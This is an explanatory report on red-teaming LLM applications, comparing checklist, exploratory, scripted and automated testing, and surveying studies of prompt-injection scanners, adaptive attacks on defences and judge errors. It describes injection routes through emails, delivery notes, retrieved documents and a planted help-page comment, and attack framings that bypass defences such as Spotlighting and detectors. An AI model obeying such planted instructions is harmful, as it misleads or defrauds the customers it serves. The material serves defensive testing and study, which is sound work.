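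To test permissions, the testers inject commands, forge control signals and check what happens when somebody withdraws a permission. In the shop, they might start a session, revoke the assistant's access to refunds, and see whether the session can still issue a refund. Another category, "checker out of the loop", covers failures to alert the person or system that should intervene. The testers push the agent past a safety threshold, suppress the alert and see whether the fallback works. They also examine how far the damage from one compromised agent can spread (the "blast radius") and whether the logs let an investigator trace an action to its cause.

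The AI Exchange recommends running single-turn and multi-turn tests separately, because an agent's resistance to a single message doesn't predict how it will behave over a whole session, and a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. It also recommends choosing an attacker's goal, such as stealing data, and pursuing it across several sessions and routes, as the testers did with the two refund emails.

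Retrieval can cause a false pass. A tester might plant an instruction in a help article, ask the assistant a question and see nothing go wrong only because the search never returned the article. The AI Exchange's procedure avoids this by splitting the test into stages. The tester first adds the document through the route that real documents take, then confirms that a search retrieves it, and only then tests whether the model follows the planted instruction. If the attack fails, the tester knows at which stage.

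The tester should also query the search index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a document that the user has no right to see, the test fails, even if the model refuses to repeat the contents. As with the refund function, the model's refusal can hide a missing check in the code.

### Points in the product's life

NIST's generative AI profile, which OWASP summarises, recommends that teams consider a system's lifecycle stage (design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning). It also recommends identifying the source of each risk and whether its scope is the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem.

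Testing at different stages can reveal different problems in the support assistant. During design, a reviewer could notice that the 30-day limit exists only in a planned system prompt, when moving it into the refund function would take very little work. Before launch, testers can attack the working application. During operation, they can test it again when the developers add a memory feature. When the shop retires the assistant, somebody should check that its login credentials no longer work and that no customer summaries remain where they shouldn't.

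Ofcom recommends a new assessment after every major change, and assessments both before and after developers add safeguards. It cites a 2023 investigation by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their chatbots' safeguards, but five months later NewsGuard found that the chatbots still produced false narratives to the same degree. This example concerns misinformation, not prompt injection, but it shows why systems need retesting even after a developer announces a fix.

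OWASP suggests assessing responses weekly or more often. A company couldn't afford to repeat a full engagement every week, so the frequent tests would have to be largely automatic. A person would still need to do new reconnaissance, at least when the application gains a feature or a data source. OWASP also wants red teams to check the monitoring of live systems. If testers attempt prompt injection and no alert goes off, the missing alert is also a finding.

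### Labour, time and repeatability

Ofcom estimated the cost of a fictional exercise in which a large social media service tests a chatbot for eating-disorder content. It assumed the exercise would take 12 people a total of 143 person-days. The team uses 10,000 prompts, most of which a language model generates by varying the team's own prompts.

| Work | Person-days |
| --- | --- |
| Assembling the team, setting objectives and developing scenarios | 43 |
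| Running the exercise | 55 |
| Analysing results and drafting the report | 45 |

These figures exclude computing costs and the cost of any fixes. They are also for a service's first exercise, and Ofcom expects later ones to be cheaper. A security test of the shop's assistant would need different specialists and probably far fewer people, so the total is a poor guide to its budget. The breakdown is more useful because it shows that the attacks take up less than two-fifths of the time, so a budget for the attacks alone would leave out most of the work.

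Hiring experts can be expensive. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 before its release, for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour. Their fees would total $50,000 to $200,000, before counting OpenAI's own staff. The AI Exchange recommends teams with skills in both AI and offensive security, plus search engineering if the application retrieves documents. NIST, quoted by OWASP, also links the quality of red teaming to the team's background and expertise.

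However, testers don't always need specialist knowledge of AI. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each flaw they found in its generative AI features. A member of its safety team said that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Those filters were meant to block harmful images, so the same may not be true of attacks that require understanding how an application stores and retrieves data.

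Ofcom warns that phased tests are also hard to compare, even within one organisation. If a second team tested the support assistant and never noticed the saved summaries, its clean report wouldn't show that the assistant had become safer. The AI Exchange asks testers to record the steps that reproduce each finding and how often they work, and to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. This makes a finding repeatable, but doesn't guarantee that another team would have found it.

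### The "security theater" criticism

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every AI risk comes close to security theater, which means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming should test, who should do it or what the testers should report.

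All six exercises found problematic behaviour, yet none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half resulted in published examples of the behaviour. It was often hard to tell whether the developers had fixed the problems, because they gave few details of what they had changed. Outsiders may therefore learn very little from the fact that a company has red-teamed its product.

Feffer and colleagues report that some testers with little time kept returning to risks where harmful output was easy to produce, so risks that were harder to trigger may have gone untested. This can be a particular problem for phased testing, because following up an early success is part of the method. After discovering the late-refund flaw, the shop's testers could spend all their remaining time on variations of it and never open the help articles. Setting minimum coverage in advance, as the AI Exchange advises,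 is a sensible protection against this.

The criticism is narrower than the phrase "security theater" suggests. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and that red teaming revealed harmful behaviour in every case they examined that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their work also deals mainly with models. Of the 104 papers, 69 considered only risks on which people may reasonably disagree, such as what counts as hate speech. There is much less room for disagreement about whether the shop paid a refund against its own rules, so application testers can define failure more precisely.

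Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. They also want every report to cover the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developers did about the findings, and what other evaluations took place.

The later guidance addresses some of this. It is fairly strong on fixes, since the AI Exchange calls for an action plan, an estimate of the remaining risk and a retest. The AI Exchange also calls for success rates and a list of what the testers left out, which makes it harder to present a narrow test as a general assurance.

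Phased testing leaves the scope of red teaming partly open. OWASP's definition covers security, safety, trust and performance, and its guide includes bias and hallucination as well as data theft. Teams must therefore agree on the scope of each engagement. They must also decide how much failure to tolerate, because OWASP has left guidance on thresholds to a later edition. The AI Exchange limits its tests to security, but the owner still decides which harms are acceptable.

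Reporting remains weak for people outside the company. OWASP's guide asks for the test case, evidence, impact and recommended fix for each finding, but not the time or money spent. A company can also follow the guide without publishing anything. Ofcom encourages firms to share their results as widely as possible, but its paper isn't formal guidance.

According to Ofcom, some developers are wary of a prescriptive standard because it could lock in one approach while the field is still young. This is a good argument against prescribing a single method of attack. It is a much weaker argument against a reporting standard, because any team can state how many hours it worked, what it was trying to achieve and which parts of the system it didn't test.

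## What happened when scripted and exploratory testing were compared on ordinary software?

Guides to checklist-based and phased testing mostly rely on reasoning and examples, so they don't show which method finds more flaws. A limited search found no study that tried both on the same LLM application. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have compared exploratory tests with scripted tests, which testers write in advance.

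Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, tested OpenMRS, a medical-records web application of almost four million lines used by clinics and hospitals in several countries. They used scripted and exploratory manual testing, automated dynamic tools that send malformed input to the running application, and automated static tools that scan its source code for suspicious patterns. Much of the data came from students on a graduate security course at North Carolina State University.

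### How the testers worked

The scripted tests were based on the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for web applications. Each requirement, or control, specifies what to verify, and the tester works out the steps for a particular application. For example, one control requires the application to check new passwords against a list of common or breached ones. In the OpenMRS test for this control, the tester logs in as an administrator and tries to create an account with a very common password. OpenMRS fails the test if it accepts the password.

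The researchers built the suite around the standard's most basic level. They dropped 44 controls that didn't apply, such as one about mail servers, which left 87. Students wrote more than 390 tests, but the teams worked separately and many chose the same easy controls. The researchers removed the duplicates, kept 86 of the students' tests, and wrote another 45 to fill gaps. The final suite had 131 test cases and covered 63 of the 87 controls.

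At the end of the course, 62 students each spent three hours on exploratory testing, attacking OpenMRS without a test plan. They were not allowed to reuse their old tests. They recorded their screens and described aloud what they were trying, such as changing a value in a web address to see what would happen. When they found a vulnerability, they paused the recording and wrote down how to reproduce it.

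The students reported 484 vulnerabilities, of which 185 remained after the researchers removed errors and duplicates. Several passages in the paper give 229 without explaining the difference, but the tables consistently use 185. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (Elder, Shu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same exercise, gives 191.

### What each technique found

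| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe | Missed by the other three techniques | OWASP web Top Ten categories | Average found per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 7 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 0.55 |
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 7 | 1.17 |

The categories come from OWASP's Top Ten for web applications, which is separate from its list for LLM applications. The highest possible score was nine because no technique tested for outdated third-party components.

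Static tools found by far the most vulnerabilities, but most were minor. Only one of the flaws they found was also found by another technique, so they couldn't replace manual testing. Exploratory testing found the largest number of severe vulnerabilities. It found more of these than scripted testing mainly because it found more vulnerabilities overall, as the proportion that were severe was similar for both methods (89% for exploratory testing and 86% for scripted testing).

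Of the 185 flaws that exploratory testing found, 100 were cross-site scripting, the same flaw as in the banking chatbot example. The scripted tests found two. The checklist included cross-site scripting, but the scripted suite had only about two tests for each control it covered, whereas exploratory testers could try the same trick in one form field after another.

The researchers' counting method may also have widened this gap. They counted two flaws separately if developers could fix them independently, and when they weren't sure, they assumed that developers could. They later merged three flaws found by exploratory testing, all from one shared search function, after feedback from university students who were helping OpenMRS fix the flaws. Some of the 100 cross-site scripting flaws may also share a cause. Excluding all cross-site scripting flaws, exploratory testing still found more, 85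 to 35.

Scripted testing's lead in coverage, nine categories to seven, comes from a single vulnerability that the researchers classified under two headings. One of these is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf, as in the video service that Microsoft's red team tested. The lead would have disappeared if a tester had noticed that one flaw while exploring.

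Even so, the scripts found 11 flaws that all the other techniques missed, including three weak password rules. Password rules are easy to check but not very exciting to attack, so people choosing their own targets might plausibly skip some of them.

### Effort behind the totals

Sixty-two students each spent three hours on exploratory testing, for a total of 186 hours before counting the researchers' review. Elder and colleagues don't say how many hours went into the 37 finds from scripted testing, so the totals can't show that exploration is five times as productive.

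The hourly rates are a fairer comparison because they account for time and come from the same group of students. For each technique, the researchers used reports from 12 student teams, after removing one outlier. The rate for exploratory testing was about three times the rate for scripted testing, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

These rates measure individual productivity, so a flaw that two students found counted towards both of their rates. Together, the students found only about one distinct vulnerability per hour over the 186 hours of testing, less than half the average individual rate. A company that hired 62 exploratory testers would pay for many duplicate findings.

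The way hours were counted also favours exploratory testing. Elder (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, reports that several students thought they did well partly because they knew more about OpenMRS and security by the end of the course. They had effectively done much of their reconnaissance in earlier assignments, and the exploratory rate doesn't include those hours. It probably also excludes time spent writing up vulnerabilities, since students paused the recording to do so. The scripted rate includes time spent planning tests as well as running them.

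The assignments also gave scripted testers less freedom to look for vulnerabilities, because each team had to write ten of its 30 tests about logging, even if it expected to find few flaws there. And the hourly rate attributes all the time spent writing a test to its first run, although a team can reuse the test after every update.

It is hard to say how much of the threefold difference would remain after correcting for all this. The students also reported their own times. Results from the static tools show how much a rate can depend on the people and the task. Students found 1.17 vulnerabilities an hour with these tools, while the researchers estimated their own rate at 18 to 32 an hour. The students were less experienced, and they also had to explain how to fix each real vulnerability, which made their task slower.

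### The earlier studies found the opposite

Elder and colleagues were replicating two earlier studies of medical-records software. Austin and Williams (2011), in *One technique is not enough*, tested OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR with the same four techniques. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third application, PatientOS. All three had fewer than 500,000 lines of code. Elder and colleagues give the earlier results alongside their own:

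| Application | Scripted finds | Scripted finds per hour | Exploratory finds | Exploratory finds per hour | Exploratory testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEMR | 63 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.40 | Six people, 30 hours in total |
| Tolven eCHR | 36 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.00 | One person, 15 hours |
| PatientOS | 37 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.07 | One person, 14 hours |
| OpenMRS | 37 | 0.69 | 185 | 2.22 | 62 people, 186 hours in total |

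Scripted testing found more flaws than exploratory testing on all three of the earlier applications, both in total and per hour. The choice of tests explains part of this. Of the 137 scripted tests that Austin and her co-authors ran on each application, 58 concerned logging and auditing. Logging flaws made up 99 of the 136 flaws found by scripted testing, while the exploratory testers found no logging flaws.

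Of the 63 flaws that scripted testing found in OpenEMR, 37 were logging flaws. If every scripted test took the same time and only the logging tests found logging flaws, the other scripted tests found about 0.39 flaws an hour, close to the exploratory rate of 0.40. This rough calculation suggests that scripted testing did better on OpenEMR largely because its list included logging, where the application was weak and which the exploratory testers ignored.

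The results probably also depend on who does the exploring. Two of the earlier applications had only one exploratory tester, and someone else might have done much better. The 62 students had spent a semester studying a broad security standard, which Elder, Shu and colleagues think may have helped them explore, although the study had no control group to test this. If it did help, exploratory testing's success on OpenMRS was partly due to the checklist.

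The ranking of the two manual methods therefore depends on what is on the list and who is exploring. In the replication, as in the original study, each technique found vulnerabilities that the others missed. That finding is much better supported than any claim that one technique is best.

### What carries over to LLM applications?

Exploratory testing is an imperfect stand-in for phased testing. In both, testers use what they have just learned to choose the next test. But the students had no stages for reconnaissance or threat modelling, and no rule about minimum coverage. A phased engagement can also include scripted tests, such as the five direct requests to the support assistant's refund function. The OpenMRS result at most supports letting testers adapt as they go. It doesn't show that any particular order of stages works.

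The students' inexperience could affect the comparison in either direction, because professionals might be much better at exploring but might also write more thorough scripts. Of the 48 students who had worked in industry and described their experience clearly, 20 had done no security work there. Testers of LLM applications must also have some understanding of how text moves between documents, memory and tools, which these students didn't need.

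OpenMRS is also predictable in a way that an LLM application isn't. Two people ran each scripted test to catch human error, and if they disagreed, a third ran it and the majority decided. This works well for a password check, but it would wrongly pass an LLM application when a prompt injection succeeded in one of three attempts. Scripted and exploratory testing both need repeated runs on an LLM application, and repetition may slow exploratory testers more. A program can replay a saved test overnight, but a person who changes one word of an attack has to wait for several runs before knowing whether the change helped.

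Web checklists are also more mature than those for LLM applications. One ASVS control, for example, allows no more than 100 failed login attempts an hour on one account. Tests for prompt injection have no equivalent number because an attacker can reword the instruction indefinitely. This suggests a checklist would do worse on an LLM application than on OpenMRS, at least for attacks on the model. The OpenMRS evidence applies more directly to permission checks, login rules and other ordinary code around the model.

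The cross-site scripting result probably applies best to LLM applications. The list included the right kind of flaw, but the scripts covered too few of the places where it could occur. A team testing the support assistant could make the same mistake by testing indirect prompt injection in the email body but never in the delivery note.

A direct comparison on an LLM application would have to avoid the problems in the OpenMRS study. Researchers could randomly assign testers to a checklist or a phased method, give each group identical copies of an application that neither had seen, and allow the same number of hours, including time for reconnaissance and writing tests. They would also need to repeat every successful attack, count flaws by their underlying cause, and test several applications. Elder and colleagues estimate that establishing differences in the number of vulnerabilities found would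 take at least 10 to 20 more applications, which they considered impractical for systems as large as OpenMRS. This is less of an obstacle for LLM applications, because a small support assistant would take much less work to test.

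## How well do fixed tests find prompt injection?

Many teams automate their checklists with a scanner, a program that sends stored attacks to an application and counts how many succeed. These attacks are a fixed test set, written in advance and replayed unchanged against every target. An adaptive attacker changes an attack based on how the target behaves. Researchers have tried both fixed and adaptive attacks on some of the same defences and agents, so this evidence is more direct than that from OpenMRS, although most of it comes from simulated applications.

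### How a checklist becomes an automated run

For the shop's support assistant, a checklist entry on indirect prompt injection might become a file of 50 emails, each with a different planted instruction. A connector passes each email to a copy of the application and collects the reply. The scanner repeats every attack several times, and a judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The share of attempts marked as successes is the attack success rate (ASR) by attempt.

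The judge can be a fixed rule or a second language model. A rule might look for a refusal phrase or a secret string in the reply. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer for the same reply. A model judge applies written criteria to the attack and the reply together, so it can handle wording that nobody foresaw, but it costs more to run.

The connector can also distort the result. In his University of Washington thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) warns that an application may reject requests that arrive too fast. The scoring code in his attack generator doesn't distinguish the resulting error message from a failed attack. A scanner with the same fault would make an overloaded application look secure.

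*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which promotes a rival product, lists garak, PyRIT and promptfoo among the most widely adopted tools.

| Tool | Where the attacks come from | Usual judge | Can it adapt its attacks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Mostly stored prompts | Mostly fixed rules | Mostly no |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | A language model, or the user's own prompts | A language model | Yes, over a conversation |
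| promptfoo | A language model, using a description of the application | A language model | Yes, with an iterative strategy |

garak is the closest of the three to a checklist. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probes in it, usually with one to five probes each, and every probe specifies both the prompts and how to judge the replies.

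PyRIT is more of a toolkit for building tests. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes PyRIT's multi-turn mode, in which one model attacks the target, another judges each reply, and the conversation continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. Users can rewrite the instructions for both models, which gives them a lot of freedom but also takes a lot of work.

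In promptfoo, each plugin generates attacks for a particular kind of flaw, and strategies determine how to deliver them. One strategy only disguises an attack's spelling, while another rewrites the attack after each failure. A promptfoo user can therefore run either a fixed or an adaptive test, and readers can't tell which was run from a report that names only the tool.

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by a consultant at the security company, shows how much a pass rate can depend on whether the tests rewrite failed attacks. The consultant built a chatbot that could check the weather, fetch company documents and send email. Ordinary users were allowed only to check the weather, but the code didn't enforce this. The application told the model each user's role and relied on the model to refuse other requests. The chatbot first scored 93.33% on promptfoo's access-control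 tests, which fell to 86.66% after the consultant found a successful attack that the judge had missed. With the strategy that rewrites failed attacks, it scored 73.3%.

Those percentages imply 15 tests, so the breaks rose from two to four. Fifteen tests are far too few to estimate how much adapting helps. But even the plain run revealed the missing permission check, and one break was enough to show it.

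### What fixed tests find

Jannawar tested three versions of a web chatbot he had built around a model running on his own hardware. The baseline version had a system prompt with basic safety instructions. The hardened version added instructions to resist injection and to refuse requests containing certain keywords. The third version gave the hardened chatbot a searchable database that included restricted documents.

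He collected the library's 279 prompts from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and research papers, then matched them to OWASP's 2025 list. The program sent each applicable prompt once. The table shows the share of prompts that a model judge classified as successful or possibly successful.

| Attacks | Baseline | Hardened | With document search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection and system prompt leakage (85 prompts) | 69.4% | 28.2% | 15.3% |
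| Sensitive data (52) | 46.2% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation (30) | 43.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Attacks on document search (82) | not applicable | not applicable | 40.2% |

The fixed set easily exposed the baseline version's weaknesses and showed that the extra instructions helped against known attacks. But 24 of the 85 injection prompts still worked on the hardened chatbot, which would have been enough reason for a team not to release it.

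The smaller differences are less reliable. Only 13 of the injection prompts succeeded against the version with document search, yet it had the same hardening, and the thesis doesn't explain the drop. With one attempt per prompt, some of the drop may be chance. The thesis's overall detection rates, such as 39.8% for the baseline, are also too low because they divide by all 279 prompts, when only 197 applied to the baseline. An appendix gives the correct figure of 56.3%.

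Jannawar also spent an hour attacking the hardened version by hand. The fixed prompts produced 34 clear successes across five risk categories in about 18 minutes, while he produced 16 across three categories. He reports that four findings came only from the automated run and one came only from his manual testing. The comparison is good evidence that the program was fast but weak evidence about human testers, because the only tester was Jannawar, a student who had written both the program and its target, and because several of the 34 successes may exploit the same weakness.

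For the thesis, Jannawar also wrote a program that evolves new attacks from ten old ones, keeping the most promising and having a language model rewrite them. He says it broke targets that had resisted the entire fixed library, but his own tables contradict this, since the hardened version had already failed 34 of the fixed prompts. He ran the program once per version and identified breakthroughs with a score based largely on keywords and reply length. The experiment therefore can't show that the evolved attacks reached anything the library had missed.

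The other test based on OWASP's list tested models on their own, without an application. For *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote 100 attack prompts, ten for each risk, and gave them to five of Meta's general Llama models and five Llama Guard models, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers asked every model whether each prompt was safe, and counted a detection if the answer contained the word "unsafe".

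The best model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, detected 76% of the prompts. A general model of similar size detected 73%, and two larger ones detected none. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small, specialised models often do better at security than large, general ones.

The paper's design can't support that conclusion. All 100 prompts were attacks, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for harmless text. The two models that scored zero had not been trained to follow instructions, so they may have continued the text instead of answering the question.

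Recognising an attack is different from resisting one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled all ten prompt injections as unsafe, and the paper describes it as highly resilient to injection, but the test didn't measure whether the model would have obeyed them. The result is somewhat relevant to a shop that wants to use one of these models as an email filter, but it doesn't show whether the shop's assistant would issue a wrong refund.

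### What fixed tests miss

Many developers of defences against prompt injection have tested them on fixed sets of attacks and reported that almost none succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences again. Two dealt mainly with jailbreaks, and the other ten dealt at least partly with prompt injection.

The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence. In their search method, a language model proposes variations on an attack, a program scores the target's responses, and the best variations start the next round. Another method also trains the attacking model on its successes. For some defences they used gradients, calculations from a model's internals that indicate which changes to the text might help the attack. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

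Adaptive attacks achieved an ASR above 90% against most of the 12. These rates are best read as the share of scenarios eventually broken, since an adaptive attacker gets many attempts at each one. The main results for prompt injection include:

| Defence | How it works | ASR with adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
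| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another such detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

By contrast, stored attacks on AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

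A defence can block attacks that use known wording and still fail against others. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, does not stop this attack, because obeying the attacker looks like a way of serving the user. Detectors have a similar problem with attacks that read like an office policy, because a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

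A fair objection is that few real attackers have such advantages. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power and gave the search program the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing the shop would never see. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers conventionally assume a well-resourced attacker who knows the design, and that their own aim was to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The contest also weakens the objection, because its participants had limited information and feedback but collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset. On the same subset, the search program broke 69% and the stored attacks broke none.

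Hundreds of people will find more than a short list of old prompts partly because they make more attempts, and the study can't separate this effect from that of adapting their attacks. The results are strong evidence that a near-zero score on stored attacks doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show how much a team of two testers would find.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), comes closer to separating the two. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted existing attacks unusually well. With red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks using a random sample of tasks from a simulated office, then tried them on other tasks from the same office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11%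 for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments.

The new attack was already a stored input that anyone could replay when CAISI measured that 81%. So the old test set was weak more because it was out of date than because it was fixed. A fixed set can be effective if it contains attacks recently tailored to the model in use, but finding those attacks takes adaptive testing.

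CAISI also tested whether repeated attempts made attacks more successful. Across five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful program or sending phishing emails, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every scenario had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them. The lower figure suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, so a team should report each malicious task separately. A low success rate for stealing all the user's files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

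The model in that experiment is now old. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a more recent contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack worked against every model, even though the strongest models increasingly resist known stored attacks. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success doesn't mean a model was easy to break, and CAISI reports large differences between models.

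### How often the judge is wrong

All these success rates depend on a judge. The judge can raise a false alarm over an attack that failed, which wastes the team's time, or miss an attack that worked, which lets a vulnerable application pass.

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues compared garak, PyRIT, the open-source scanner Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, using about 5,000 attack prompts on four models. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and checked the scanners' verdicts against those labels. In the worst case, garak misjudged 37% of successful attacks. The language models that judge replies in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable, but they also made mistakes.

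Some of the mistakes were very simple. One rule treated any reply containing "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply that promised to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon that the rule required. A model judge identified the harmful part of a reply that refused in its first half and complied in its second, but still recorded a refusal. The judge also raised a false alarm when it failed a model that had properly declined to help with hacking, because the model hadn't offered a way to report the request.

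Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of garak in *When Scanners Lie*, changing only the judge and keeping the attacks and replies the same. They ran 25 attack categories on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored the replies first with garak's own judges, 82% of which follow fixed rules, and then with a general-purpose language model. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. The reported attack success rate could vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge.

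Replacing the judges in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Erez and colleagues measured accuracy mainly against a third language model's verdicts, which they checked against human labels, so these figures are less solid than Brokman and colleagues' figures, which are based on hand labels. Both teams work at Fujitsu and tested models without an application around them. Many of the categories have nothing to do with prompt injection. The results show that a scanner's verdicts need checking, but not how often they would be wrong for the support assistant.

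False alarms can easily outnumber real findings when few attacks work. Suppose a scanner makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. A judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report 18 real successes and 49 false ones, so the reported attack success rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. False alarms may also have been common in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), where people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures an automated judge flagged. That study wasn't specifically about prompt injection, but its low confirmation rate is a good reason for someone to read the flagged replies before a developer starts on fixes.

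Testers who read only the flagged replies won't find the breaks that the judge missed. In NVISO's first run, the judge flagged one break and missed the other, and the consultant noticed the miss only because he reviewed the results himself. Jannawar sampled 91 verdicts, including both failures and successes, and human reviewers agreed with 86 of them. He says the judge never confused a success with a failure, but his table lists two replies that the judge marked as successes and a reviewer marked as failures.

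A bad judge does more harm when the attack program is adaptive. A program that keeps the highest-scoring attacks may end up with ones that exploit the judge's errors but don't harm the application. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

An application tester often has a better option than judging text, such as the fake payment service and the made-up street name in the earlier delivery-note test. The reply alone could mislead, since a model may claim to have issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without mentioning it. Jannawar likewise planted ten unique strings in his restricted documents, and each of the four that appeared in replies was clear proof of a leak. A string's absence doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a model could paraphrase or translate a document and leave the string out.

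### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a scanner reports that all 50 stored attacks on the support assistant failed. As with any checklist test, the shop has learned little about other wordings or about entry points the scanner never used. The judge that scored the attacks may also have marked a successful one as a failure.

A scanner that only sends prompts can't test for every risk on OWASP's 2025 list, even if its vendor claims full coverage. Jannawar tried to cover all ten entries and concluded that two of them (supply chain, and data and model poisoning) can't be tested this way, because the problem arises before anyone sends the application a prompt. For excessive agency and weaknesses in document search, he could only observe symptoms.

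A scan that confirms a working attack is much more informative than a clean one, because no number of failed attempts rules out a better attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat resistance to automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient.

Fixed tests are a sensible minimum standard. Anyone can copy a published attack, so if one works against an application, people with no particular skill can exploit it. Scans also take little enough effort to repeat after every change, including changes to the searchable documents. Jannawar recommends running them in a test environment that resembles the live one but shares none of its data.

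Fixed tests are especially useful for catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces or brings back. Suppose a stored attack worked in none of 30 runs last month and works in six of 30 after a model update. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The same judge has to mark both sets of replies, or the team could mistake a change in marking for a change in security. A team that replaces its judge along with its model should therefore keep the old replies and mark them again with the new judge.

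The test results contain a list of attacks that work on the application, so Jannawar advises encrypting them and treating them like any other penetration-testing report. Testers must also remove planted strings and documents before the database returns to normal use.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative when developers tune the application to it. If the shop's developers keep editing the system prompt until all 50 stored attacks fail, the next clean scan mostly shows that the prompt withstands those 50. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The shop could hide some of its attacks from the developers, much as CAISI tested its new attacks on tasks it hadn't used to develop them.

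It also needs new attacks. CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models in the contest were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse wasn't true, so those attacks are the best candidates for a shared test set. The set still won't include attacks that depend on the shop's own saved summaries or delivery notes. Somebody has to find those attacks by studying the application.

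## What does testing built on reconnaissance find that fixed tests miss?

Some flaws in an LLM application arise only from how its parts work together. Suppose a stranger posts a comment under the shop's help article on returns. The comment reads like an official notice and gives a new postal address for broken goods. When Ana asks the support assistant how to return her kettle, it retrieves the article and the comment together and gives her the stranger's address, so the kettle goes to a thief. Tests of the individual parts would pass. The search returned the right article, the reply contained nobody else's data, and the assistant never called the refund function. A check for invented facts would pass too, because the answer matches the retrieved text.

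The earlier indirect-injection test would also have recorded a pass, because the team had defined failure as a leaked street name or a wrongful refund. To find this flaw, a tester has to work out that strangers can write on the help pages, that the assistant reads those pages, and that customers act on its replies.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of route an influence path. Untrusted content enters an agent's work, affects a decision, and leads to an unintended action or change to stored data. Microsoft's attack on the video service followed a similar route through ordinary code, and the attack makes sense only to a tester who knows which component processes uploaded files and what the server can reach.

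### HouYi, an early staged attack

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues tried existing injection techniques on ten commercial applications, five times each. They counted partial successes on two, although their table marks three. Even these were doubtful, because two of the three were chatbots that answered a general-knowledge question, as chatbots are meant to do.

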